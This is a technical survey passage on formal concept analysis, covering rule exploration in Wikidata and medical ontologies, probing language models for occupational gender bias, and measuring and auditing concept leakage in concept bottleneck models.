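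In the simplest version, an item gets a cross for a property if it has any statement using that property. A more detailed version distinguishes the two ends of a relation, so "mother" becomes two columns, one for people whose mother is listed in Wikidata and one for people listed there as someone's mother. For a table of Angelina Jolie, Miley Cyrus, Naomi Watts and Queen Victoria, with these two columns and one for godparents, the only rule in the basis is that everyone has a mother.

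That rule is true, but it would fail in any table that included a person whose mother Wikidata doesn't list. An exploration that read blank cells as "no" would treat this person as a counterexample, even though the entry is just incomplete. A rule with only a few exceptions can therefore show editors where data may be missing. When a false rule has no exceptions in the table, an item is missing from the table.

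Hanika and colleagues suggest showing rules to Wikidata's editors, but they did not build this into the editing process. They also warn that on affordable hardware, computing the smallest basis may already take too long with 200 properties, less than 4% of Wikidata's total.

Two projects looked for missing terms in medical ontologies, a kind of gap that attribute exploration does not find. *Identification of missing concepts in biomedical terminologies using sequence-based formal concept analysis* (Zheng, Abeysinghe and Cui, 2021) compared the names of existing terms and extracted the longest run of words they shared. For example, "follicular dendritic cell sarcoma" and "interdigitating dendritic cell sarcoma" share "dendritic cell sarcoma", which the ontology lacked. A candidate had to fit under an existing broader term. This rule excluded "chest wall", which appears in the names of two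 kinds of chest wall tumor but is not itself a tumor.

The method produced 1,397 candidates for the NCI Thesaurus, a cancer vocabulary, and 7,223 for SNOMED CT, a general medical one. Zheng and colleagues found 29% of the NCI candidates and 24% of the SNOMED CT candidates in other medical vocabularies or in published titles and abstracts. This is modest evidence, because a phrase can appear in an abstract without belonging in an ontology.

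*Logical definition-based identification of potential missing concepts in SNOMED CT* compares the terms' formal definitions instead of their names and uses a language model to name the candidate concepts. It produced 23,031 candidates, 10% of which were confirmed in other vocabularies, the literature or a newer release of SNOMED CT. An editor cannot tell from either method when the list of terms is complete, whereas attribute exploration has a definite end.

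Naming the new groups is a separate problem. In *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis*, Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues (2026) had a language model name the nodes of a small data set about pizzerias, and the names changed depending on the information in the prompt.

A lattice can also show how people use a vocabulary. Cigarrán-Recuero, Gayoso-Cabada and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Annotation Activities with Formal Concept Analysis*, describe a class that wrote 75 notes on Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" and labeled them with terms chosen by their teachers. The notes were the rows and the terms were the columns. The teachers then looked at the lattice and found several kinds of problem:

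- Nobody had used five of the terms: "future", "narrator", "other" (for other characters), "devil" and "authorities".
- About 4% of the notes combined "library" with "present". All of them came from one student, who had misread the story.
- The terms "God" and "devil" were meant to cover morality, but the students' notes about God had nothing to do with morals.

The teachers corrected the student, dropped "authorities", replaced "God" and "devil" with "good" and "bad", and wrote new terms for describing the narrator. They could have found the unused terms with a simple count. The lattice was more useful for finding unexpected combinations, although 4% of 75 notes is only three notes. In an informal survey, teachers who had used the method agreed that it helped them improve their vocabularies. They also wanted automatic rules to allow or forbid certain combinations, which suggests reading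 a lattice by eye takes effort.

### Questioning a language model about occupations

A language model can take the expert's place either as a source of knowledge about the world or as the object of study, in which case the resulting rules describe the model. Blum and colleagues studied BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in text, in the second way, using a smaller and a larger version of each.

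Blum and colleagues' table had 26 columns: five periods of birth, nine parts of the world, ten occupations and two genders. To test a combination, they turned it into a sentence of the form "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer", with a blank for the pronoun. They counted the combination as possible if the model's preferred pronoun matched its gender, and as impossible otherwise.

This tests one case at a time, but an exploration needs someone to judge whole rules, so Blum and colleagues checked their current list of rules against random batches of combinations. When the model's answer disagreed with the list, they revised the list and drew another batch. They allowed at most 50, 100 or 200 of these checks and ran each version ten times per model.

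With 200 checks, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. According to these rules, priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers are never women, and nurses are never men. With 100 checks, the most reliable rules from each of the smaller models excluded women from all six occupations that the models associated with men. Of the four occupations associated with women, only nursing had a matching rule that excluded men.

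Some rules revealed exceptions that an average for each occupation would hide. In the larger BERT model, one rule was that female lawyers come from Australia. This means the model preferred "he" for lawyers from elsewhere, at least in the cases tested. The larger RoBERTa model had a similar rule about female diplomats and Oceania.

Blum and colleagues chose ten occupations that had shown clear bias in an earlier test of the same models, so it is unsurprising that the rules showed bias too. The experiment is better evidence that the method can recover a known pattern than that it can discover an unknown one.

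The word "never" also overstates what the models do. In one example about a nurse, a model gave "she" a probability of 79% and "he" 7%, so it did not treat male nurses as impossible. The rules show which pronoun is more probable and how consistently, but not by how much, so a model that preferred "she" by 51% to 49% in every sentence about nurses would produce the same rule.

Sampling was also slow, taking one to two hours per run with 50 checks and 12 to 16 hours with 200. There are only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences, counting "unknown" as an option for period, place and occupation, so it would have been possible to test them all and compute an exact basis from a table of the results. Sampling becomes necessary when there are too many combinations to test, which is also when rare exceptions are easiest to miss.

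A model's answers may not fit any list of implications, so the standard learning algorithm can run forever. It repeatedly adds an implication to exclude some combination, then drops it when the model accepts a case that the implication forbids. Blum and colleagues' version keeps the accepted cases. Once these prove that no implication can exclude the combination, the algorithm records the combination as an exception and moves on.

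### Grounding the answers in documents

Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, used language models in the other way, as a source of knowledge about the world. Their subject was rare ataxias, diseases that affect coordination. The rows are diseases and the columns are symptoms and signs. The system starts with ten common symptoms and no diseases, then repeats these steps for up to 20 rounds:

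1. Find a rule that holds in the current table but is not yet on the list.
2. Retrieve passages about relevant diseases from a collection of medical definitions.
3. Have a small language model look for a disease in those passages that breaks the rule, checking at most ten candidates.
4. Add the disease to the table if it finds one, and accept the rule if it doesn't.
5. When no rules are left to test, have the model propose new symptoms from the passages, and add some of them as columns.

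The growing set of columns breaks one of the conditions for the guarantee. True rules remain true when a column is added, because they don't involve it. But every existing row needs a value for the new column, and every possible rule involving it is undecided. Yang and Lee therefore describe the output as a set of explored rules, not a complete basis.

They compared the results with a reference table of 122 diseases and 160 symptoms that experts had compiled. The system never saw this table.

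| Language model | Diseases found | Symptoms used | Rules accepted | Rules that could be checked | Checked rules that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 18 | 46 | 99 | 22 | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 44 | 68 | 298 | 43 | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 36 | 36 | 263 | 11 | 27% |

Most of the accepted rules included symptoms that didn't match any column of the reference table, so they couldn't be checked. Most of the rest were false. One false rule, from a later run, was that all diseases with ataxia and gait disturbance also cause slurred speech and an unsteady walk. Starting with 20 symptoms instead of 10 raised the share of true rules to 42% for Gemma and 57% for Qwen, but Llama's share fell slightly, to 15%.

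These figures show the effect of answering yes whenever a short search finds nothing. The answers also contradicted one another. In the three runs that started with 20 symptoms, the system recorded 294 cases where a disease in the table broke an accepted rule, but it corrected only 14 cells in response and never withdrew a rule. The log is still useful because a human expert could start with those 294 cases instead of reviewing everything.

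To find out how much of the problem came from judging individual cells, Yang and Lee gave GPT-4o-mini the full list of diseases and symptoms and had it judge all 19,520 pairs, which cost 38 cents. Only 22% of the crosses it made were correct, and it found 54% of the true crosses. Yet 91% of the resulting rules were true in the reference table.

That high figure is probably misleading. Only 7% of the cells in the reference table have a cross, so most combinations of several symptoms never occur there, and any rule about such a combination counts as true. The completed table recovered only 36% of the rules in the reference basis.

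The models in these experiments were far weaker than the best ones available in 2026, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes when reading the passages. The documents would still be a problem, because they are short definitions that often leave out symptoms. The system treats a symptom that the text doesn't mention as absent, so an incomplete definition can produce a false counterexample to a true rule. Baader and colleagues' method would prevent this by marking the symptom as unknown. But medical definitions rarely list the symptoms a disease does not cause, so very few diseases could then refute any rule.

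## Concept leakage: definitions, measurements and the dispute over its harm

Suppose a concept bottleneck model gives the six animals these scores for "flies" (the numbers are invented):

| | Score for "flies" | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| eagle, duck | 0.9 | yes |
| bat | 0.7 | yes |
| penguin | 0.3 | no |
| otter, platypus | 0.1 | no |

With a threshold of 0.5, every animal gets the correct value for "flies". But the birds score 0.9 or 0.3 and the mammals 0.7 or 0.1, so the exact score also shows whether an animal has feathers. An output stage that receives the scores can use a number labeled "flies" to distinguish birds from mammals. Concept leakage means that the predicted concept carries information that the true concept does not.

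### How a bottleneck comes to leak

Researchers began to document the problem in 2021. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* recounts that Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image influenced each predicted concept, and found that a bottleneck can predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the image that don't show it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, the study that used random planes as concepts, showed that graded scores let the output stage use information about the task or other concepts. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed a bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no values and predicts the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction can depend on earlier ones.

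Graded scores provide room for extra information, and training can provide a reason to use it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish three ways to train a bottleneck:

- In independent training, the output stage learns from the true concepts. It never sees a predicted score during training, so it can't learn to read anything extra from one.
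- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the output stage then learns from its scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing λ × (concept error) + (task error). If λ is small, the model can gain more by distorting the concept scores to help the task than it loses in concept error.

Parisini and colleagues call a bottleneck hard if it uses independent training and yes-or-no values, and soft if it uses joint training and probabilities. In a simple demonstration, they trained both kinds to predict two concepts and output whether at least one was present. In a soft model with λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the output. With λ = 0.01, those scores looked more like predictions of the output than of the concept. Yet the hard model and the soft model with λ = 1 had essentially the same concept accuracy.

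A missing concept makes leakage more useful to the model. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumor grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

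In their experiments, removing concepts from the vocabulary increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the output stage was too simple for the task, in this case a linear stage for a task that was not a linear function of the concepts, because part of the calculation then had to happen in the concept scores. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 could make the model worse at the task or increase leakage again. Models that passed unbounded logits to the output stage leaked more than those that passed probabilities, except when λ was so low that both leaked heavily.

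### Two scores and a flying penguin

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information. I(a, b) is the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b on average, and the entropy H(a) is the number of bits needed to describe a. They write cᵢ for a true concept, ĉᵢ for its predicted value and y for the correct label, and define two scores:

- task leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))
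- inter-concept leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

In both scores, the second term subtracts what the true concepts already share. Flying animals often have feathers, for example, so a perfect predictor of "flies" would also reveal something about feathers. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

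Now suppose a yes-or-no predictor gets every value in the animal table right except one, and marks the penguin as flying:

| | Feathers | Flies (true) | Flies (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | × | × | × |
| duck | × | × | × |
| penguin | × | | × |
| bat | | × | × |
| otter | | | |
| platypus | | | |

The true columns share only 0.08 bits of information, because two of the three feathered animals fly and so does one of the three without feathers. In the predicted columns, all three feathered animals fly, which raises the shared information to 0.46 bits. The entropy of "feathers" is still 1 bit, but that of "flies" falls from 1 to 0.92 because four of the six animals are now predicted to fly. Inter-concept leakage is therefore 0.46/√(0.92 × 1) − 0.08 = 0.40.

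The same formula gives 0.64 for the graded scores at the start of this section, even though every value was correct after thresholding. Concept accuracy would rank these two predictors in the wrong order.

The penguin example also shows a weakness in the definition. Parisini and colleagues say that hard bottlenecks are free of leakage by definition, but a hard bottleneck could easily make this mistake and get a score of 0.40. An ordinary error that happens to correlate with feathers can produce the same score as a hidden signal that the output stage has learned to use. Hard models scored close to zero in the experiments, as they should, but this may not hold where concept predictions are poor.

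How much task leakage the same error causes depends on the task:

| Task | Bits from true "flies" | Bits from predicted "flies" | Task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Lays eggs | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Is aquatic | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Is a flightless bird | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0 |

The last row is odd because its error is about the penguin, the only flightless bird in the table. Someone who knew both the true and predicted values of "flies" could identify the penguin, since it is the only animal for which they differ. The score is still zero because the error loses more information about the task than it adds.

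Makonnen and colleagues (2025) proposed another information-theoretic measure of how much the learned concepts encode beyond the specified ones. This can naturally be expressed as the conditional mutual information I(ĉ; y | c), the information that the predicted concept adds about y when the true concept is already known. For the flightless bird, it is 0.46 bits. It is never smaller than the difference I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y), because the true and predicted values together reveal at least as much about y as the predicted value alone.

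The two approaches also disagree about complete vocabularies. If the task is "has feathers" and the vocabulary includes "feathers", the full set of true concepts determines the answer, so conditional task leakage is zero, but Parisini and colleagues' score for "flies" is 0.38. The second score is more useful to someone reading an explanation, because an output that seems to depend on flying may actually depend on feathers.

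### What the measurements have found

Accuracy alone does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy on three artificial datasets. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and measured how much worse each model performed than an output stage trained separately on true concepts.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
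|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| | logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| | logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

The last model's predictions were all correct until its concept scores were replaced with the true concept values. Its output stage evidently relied on information in the scores that the true values did not contain. Across eight dataset settings, task leakage correlated with this drop in accuracy at 0.49 to 0.84. Inter-concept leakage correlated with it at 0.41 to 0.86, but the correlation was not statistically significant in three of the settings.

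A large shortfall is good evidence of leakage, but a small one does not rule leakage out. The concept embedding model, for example, has two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and switches between them when a person corrects the concept. If training includes such corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector is correct for the image. Correcting the concept then improves the answer partly because it selects the more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets, one of which was CUB, a collection of bird photographs.

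Scores can also be low because they measure the wrong part of a model. In concept embedding models, stronger concept training reduced leakage in the predicted probabilities but increased the information about other concepts in the vectors, which the output stage uses. A model can also bypass its concepts through an extra channel, leaving the concept scores free of leakage. One model in Skirzyński and colleagues' synthetic robot benchmark had a near-zero leakage score for this reason.

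Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measured task leakage in six kinds of bottleneck on three image datasets. The three hard models showed almost none, and the three soft ones consistently more. The most striking evidence comes from their accuracy figures for PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, such as "bird wing" and "car body":

| PartImageNet | Task accuracy |
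|---|---|
| Three hard bottlenecks | 9–10% |
| Classifier given the true concepts | about 12% |
| Three soft bottlenecks | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network | 77% |

If the true concepts support only about 12% accuracy, most of the soft models' accuracy must come from something else in their scores. This comparison is easier to interpret than a leakage score, but it works only when the vocabulary is clearly incomplete. On CUB, where the concepts determine the species, hard and soft models all reached 70–74%, so accuracy can't be used to detect leakage there.

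Alshami and colleagues suggest that high concept accuracy limits leakage. Their own results give little reason to rely on this, since the soft models on PartImageNet had concept accuracies of 98–99%. In the pairs of models above, concept accuracy was also nearly the same with and without heavy leakage.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that an image of a train might get the labels of a tulip. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image, so a model that depends on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A hard bottleneck and Park's own model, which both pass on only yes-or-no values, each scored 1.0%. A bottleneck that models correlations between concepts scored 5.0%. A label-free bottleneck, which gets its concept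 labels from an image-and-text model and passes on graded scores, reached 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels.

This is strong evidence that the label-free design can work without meaningful concepts. But the test involves training a new model, so it doesn't show whether a particular trained model works this way. It can also miss leakage that depends on learning real concepts. For example, a predictor has to learn something about birds before it can confuse flying with having feathers, and it can't learn that from shuffled labels.

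Park also gave the true concepts to the models trained on correct labels. With all concepts revealed, the hard bottleneck and Park's model became more accurate, while the label-free model became much less accurate. Like the shortfall, this test can miss leakage, because a leaky model can pass if it learned to handle corrections during training.

### The case for benign leakage

Most researchers regard leakage as a defect that undermines interventions and explanations. An intervention may overwrite hidden information along with the concept, which makes its effect unpredictable. An explanation that lists only the concepts leaves out part of what determined the answer.

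Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is necessary because concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. With an incomplete vocabulary, a bottleneck that passes on only the listed concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it. On PartImageNet, accuracy is about 10% without leakage and more than 70% with it.

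Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation has a part that an intervention changes and a remainder that meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the remainders together contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the true concepts.
- Localization: given everything else in the bottleneck, the changeable part adds as much information about the label as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

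To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the task error when every concept is set to its true value. If interventions change only their own part and the output stage is flexible enough, minimizing this term is equivalent to maximizing sufficiency. Localization is much harder to enforce directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to emerge anyway because using the corrected value is simpler for a network than storing the same information elsewhere.

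The main experiments use CUB, which has 200 species and 112 concepts in 28 groups, such as wing color. For the incomplete version, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly kept seven groups, which contain 22 concepts. The models received the true values of more and more concepts, one group at a time.

| Model | Effect of corrections with 112 concepts | Effect with 22 concepts | Effect with 22 concepts and the added training term |
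|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck (very little leakage) | large improvement | improvement | not needed |
| Concept embedding model trained with random corrections | large improvement | similar to the independent bottleneck or better | not needed |
| Concept embedding model trained without them | slight improvement | almost none | clear improvement |
| Joint bottleneck with logits | improvement | almost none | clear improvement |
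| Bottleneck with 500 extra unlabeled units | improvement | almost none | clear improvement |

With the added training term, the bottleneck with extra units identified 73.3% of the birds in the incomplete version before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. It predicted the concepts almost equally well and benefited more from corrections, so leakage doesn't necessarily make interventions ineffective.

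Leakage can still do harm when concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga tested a joint bottleneck with one probability per concept on a version of the animal dataset AwA2 that kept only nine of its 85 concepts. Correcting a concept in this model overwrites any information leaked through its probability. With the added training term, the model started out more accurate than the independent bottleneck, but its accuracy fell when the corrections began, as critics of leakage would predict. The bottleneck with 500 extra units avoids this problem because corrections do not change those units. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may seriously harm interventions when new images differ from the training images.

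The results for concept embedding models are weaker evidence, since alignment leakage could produce the same improvement. Localization would rule this out, because the corrected part could then add no more than the true concept does. But Espinosa Zarlenga did not measure localization directly, so it is uncertain whether the leakage in these models is benign by the paper's own definition. The bottleneck with extra units avoids this problem because a correction there only sets one number to 0 or 1.

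CUB also makes corrections unusually powerful because, as in AwA2, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a correction can supply information that is not in the picture. In Park's experiments, five corrections raised accuracy from 72% to 97%. Leaky and non-leaky models both benefit from this, so the comparison between them is fair, but corrections by a person looking at the photograph would probably help less.

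Park's model shows that leakage isn't always needed for accuracy. It sorts images into hidden groups with typical combinations of concepts, such as all-black birds, so when someone corrects one prediction, it can revise the others. On the complete CUB data, it reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary soft bottleneck. The dispute is therefore mainly about incomplete vocabularies, where no model restricted to the listed concepts could match an unrestricted one.

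### Why explanations are harder to defend

Espinosa Zarlenga responds to the worry about explanations by arguing that the real problem is incompleteness, because a bottleneck that lacks a concept can't fully explain its predictions even if it has no leakage. But this argument doesn't distinguish explaining why an answer is correct from explaining why the model gave it.

The duck and the penguin from the earlier example have the same row if the vocabulary lacks "flies". If the task is to predict whether each animal can fly, a bottleneck without leakage gets one of them wrong, but the listed concepts fully account for how it got from concepts to answer. A leaky bottleneck may get both right, but its explanation lists feathers, aquatic and eggs for both animals and so leaves out whatever led to the different predictions.

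Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which five inputs the output stage weights most heavily for each species in the independent bottleneck and in the one with 500 extra units. With the added training term, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting points. Without the term, the overlap was 2.0. The training term therefore makes the model use the listed concepts more like the independent bottleneck does.

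The extra units must matter in this case, because the model with many concepts corrected was more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all of them corrected. The overlap is compatible with this. The extra units' values have no fixed range, so a small weight can multiply a large value, and 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that successful interventions are poor evidence that a set of concepts explains a network's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network without a bottleneck, chose 22 of its units, and set them to the true concept values during part of the training. The training objective did not reward these units for predicting the concepts. The network still learned to respond to corrections, and the units came to match the concepts fairly well, with an average ROC-AUC of 81% (50% is guessing and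 100% is perfect). But the network's answer could also depend on all the other units in the layer, so a list of the 22 concepts would be a very incomplete explanation of that answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga's strongest point is that a partial explanation can still be useful. A bird-watcher who wants accurate identifications and a way to give the model hints has good reason to prefer the leaky model. A partial explanation is much less useful to an auditor checking whether a medical model relies on information it shouldn't, because that information could be in the part the explanation doesn't name.

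The paper also objects that claims about interpretability are unfalsifiable unless critics say how to measure it. One could measure interpretability by finding pairs of images with the same concept values, swapping their extra units, and counting how often the model's answer changes. If the answer rarely changed, the listed concepts would account for most of the model's behavior despite the leakage. The experiments on CUB do not include such a test. For models that store the extra information in the concept scores, one could round the scores to yes or no and count the changed answers, although rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

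## What comparing implication bases would reveal about leakage

A leakage score measures how much extra information a predicted concept carries. Fixing or auditing a model also requires knowing which concepts are involved and on which inputs, and implications could show this. If "feathers → flies" holds among a model's predictions but not among the true labels, the link between feathers and flying is stronger in the predictions than in the labels. The inputs to examine are the animals labeled as having feathers but not flying.

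No published study appears to have compared implication bases in this way. Vemuri and colleagues, who believe they were the first to apply formal concept analysis to concept-based image models, use the lattice to train a model rather than to check one. The comparison is therefore a proposal, although several published methods carry out parts of it.

### Testing each rule in the other table

The comparison needs a set of inputs with known concept labels:

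1. Build one table from the true labels and one from the model's predictions, with the same rows and columns.
2. Compute the implication basis of each table.
3. Test every rule from the predictions in the true table. A rule that fails there is a predicted-only rule, and may be a sign of leakage or of a shortcut.
4. Test every rule from the true labels in the predicted table. If a rule fails there, the predictions are inconsistent with it.

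In the leaky penguin table, the predictor got every cell right except that it marked the penguin as flying. The two bases are:

| True labels | Predictions |
|---|---|
| feathers → eggs | feathers → flies, eggs |
| flies, eggs → feathers | flies, eggs → feathers |
| flies, aquatic → feathers, eggs | flies, aquatic → feathers, eggs |
| fur, eggs → aquatic | fur, eggs → aquatic |
| feathers, fur, aquatic, eggs → flies | – |

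The basis shrinks from five rules to four, but the missing rule still holds in the predictions. It dropped out because it now follows from "feathers → flies". This is why steps 3 and 4 test rules in the tables instead of comparing the two lists line by line. The only difference the test finds is that "feathers → flies" holds in the predictions but fails for the penguin in the true table. Of the 1,024 possible implications, 525 hold in the predictions and 501 in the true labels. All 24 extra ones follow once "feathers → flies" is added to the true rules.

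The lattice shrinks from 14 nodes to 12. The sets {feathers, eggs} and {feathers, aquatic, eggs} are no longer closed, because the closure of each now includes "flies". The model also can no longer distinguish the duck from the penguin, because it predicts the same row for both.

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) calls a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with the truth and inconsistent if it breaks a known rule. The penguin's predicted row is incorrect but consistent, since it obeys all five true rules. Checking the predictions against known rules would therefore miss the leak. If the predictor had missed the penguin's eggs instead, the predictions would break "feathers → eggs" and obey the false rule "feathers, eggs → flies", and the comparison would have found both differences.

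### Existing checks for broken rules

Step 4 resembles checks that researchers already run. In *LogicNet*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested predictions about faces, such as "mustache" and "no beard", against a list of logical rules. On one dataset, a standard network's average accuracy fell from 79% to 49% when they counted logically inconsistent predictions as wrong. The method with the highest ordinary accuracy dropped from 86% to 40%. It had been tuned to predict more attributes as present, which creates more chances for a contradiction. Accuracy fell only from 84% to 72% with Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains the network against a second network that judges consistency.

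Some of their rules require exactly one of several options, such as one description of where a beard grows. Implications can't state that at least one option must hold, so a basis would miss cases where none does.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) counts how often predictions break rules that the data never breaks. It compares CompGCN and UniKER, two models that fill in missing family relationships. CompGCN ranked the correct answers higher, but it averaged 426 violations per strict rule, against 62.5 for UniKER. One rule was that if X is the brother of Y and Y is the sister of Z, then X is the brother of Z. In one run, CompGCN broke it in 1,160 of 4,626 cases and UniKER in 35 of 3,158.

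Both studies start from rules about the world and look for predictions that break them. Finding the penguin's rule requires starting instead from rules in the predictions and looking for true cases that break them.

### A threshold can hide the leak

Suppose the model gives the three flying animals a "flies" score of 0.95, the penguin 0.45, and the otter and platypus 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the predicted table matches the true one, so no rule changes. But the score still separates the penguin from the otter and platypus. The formula for inter-concept leakage gives 0.37 for "flies" and "feathers", nearly as much as the 0.40 when the penguin's entry was wrong.

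Adding a second column, "flies above 0.3", reveals the leak. It has a cross for the eagle, duck, penguin and bat, so "feathers → flies above 0.3" holds in the predictions. True labels are 0 or 1, so in the true table the new column matches "flies", and the implication fails because the penguin has feathers but doesn't fly. The predicted lattice also gains a node for the four animals that have feathers or fly, a group that no combination of the original columns picks out.

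The extra column also creates differences that mean little. The rule "flies above 0.3 → flies above 0.5" holds for the true labels but fails for the predictions whenever a score lies between the two thresholds. This shows only that the model was unsure, so the comparison should exclude such rules.

One extra column may not reveal every leak. In the example where birds scored 0.9 or 0.3 and mammals 0.7 or 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 gives the predicted-only rule "feathers → flies above 0.2", and a threshold of 0.8 gives "flies above 0.8 → feathers". In the true table, the penguin breaks the first rule and the bat breaks the second. A finer scale can reveal more leaks, but more rules may also hold by chance.

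### Adding the answer as a column

The same method can test for task leakage if the table includes the answer. Suppose the task is to tell aquatic animals from land animals, and the vocabulary lacks "aquatic". The table then has columns for feathers, fur, flight and eggs, plus one for each answer.

*On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) describes how to find rules from concepts to answers. The method forms a rule from the columns shared by some examples with the same answer, and rejects it if an example with a different answer also has all those columns. The only two rules that pass here are "fur, eggs → aquatic" and "fur, flies → land animal". The eagle and the duck again have identical rows, so no rule from the true concepts can give the right answer for either.

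Now suppose the model's "flies" score is 0.9 for the eagle and the bat, 0.6 for the duck, and 0.1 for the rest. The rule "flies above 0.8 → land animal" then holds in the predictions and gives the eagle's answer. It fails in the true table, where the duck also flies but is aquatic. Since the true concepts can't separate the eagle from the duck, the rule must rely on extra information in the score. A rule that gives the duck's answer needs a negated column, as in "flies above 0.5, not above 0.8 → aquatic".

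If the answer columns hold the correct answers, such a rule shows that the score contains extra information about the task. Replacing the correct answers with the model's own shows whether the model's answers follow the same pattern. The rule doesn't prove in either case that the output stage uses the score this way, which would take an intervention to establish.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, come closest to this test. They use decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. They rejected the obvious approach of training one tree on true concepts and another on predicted scores, because the two trees may ask entirely different questions. Instead, they proceed in stages:

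1. Train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum number of examples at the end of each path.
2. For each path, replace the true values of the concepts on that path with the model's scores, and keep the true values of the others.
3. Try to extend the path with a new tree under the same minimum.
4. If the path can be extended, count the reduction in uncertainty about the answer as leakage.

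A test on bird photographs gives a real example like that of the eagle and the duck. With 45 of the usual 112 concepts, the true concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The model's scores still separated them because it gave red-bellied woodpeckers a probability below 70% for a solid breast pattern.

For handwritten sixes, eights and nines, the method extended three of 15 paths when the concept predictor was trained separately from the task, and six when the two were trained together. On one path, accuracy rose from 45% to 58% with separate training and to 81% with joint training, where the new split supplied 0.97 bits about the answer.

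These large gains are convincing, but the smallest ones may be due to chance. One reported split gained only 0.006 bits. A graded score can split a group at many points, and with that many options, a column of random numbers could also produce a small gain.

Methods that extract rules from concept-based models usually produce a formula for each class. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) describes one such family, Logic Explained Networks, whose formulas list alternative combinations of concepts. Each combination can serve as the premise of an implication, with negated columns representing absent concepts.

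Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that these formulas can be poor explanations when concepts are missing. For one popular extraction method, the formulas' fidelity to the model's predictions was 78% for digits, 56% for hospital patients and 47% for birds. They attribute the low fidelity to formulas that fit several classes at once because a concept needed to tell those classes apart is missing. If a model's predictions differ greatly from those of its formulas, the model may be using something the formulas can't express.

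### What rules and mutual information each miss

An implication is easier to act on than an average leakage score. In the leaky penguin table, inter-concept leakage averages only 0.08 over all ten pairs of concepts. The pairwise scores point to two pairs, "flies" with "feathers" and "flies" with "fur", but they don't identify the penguin. The implication "feathers → flies" includes both concepts in the first pair, and its counterexample in the true table is the penguin.

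The disadvantage of comparing exact bases is that one exception can remove a rule. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 birds, 200 of them flightless, and a model marks 190 of the flightless ones as flying. The rule "feathers → flies" fails in both tables, so the exact bases may show no difference. Mutual information would still change, and so would the rule's confidence, which rises from 80% in the true labels to 99% in the predictions.

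Delplanque and colleagues score compliance with rules that have exceptions by dividing the rate at which predictions break a rule by the rate at which the data breaks it. They read a value below 1 as better compliance than the data's. The score could be adapted to look for leakage. Here it is 1% divided by 20%, or 0.05, and a value this far below 1 would be a reason for suspicion, because a faithful model should reproduce the exceptions.

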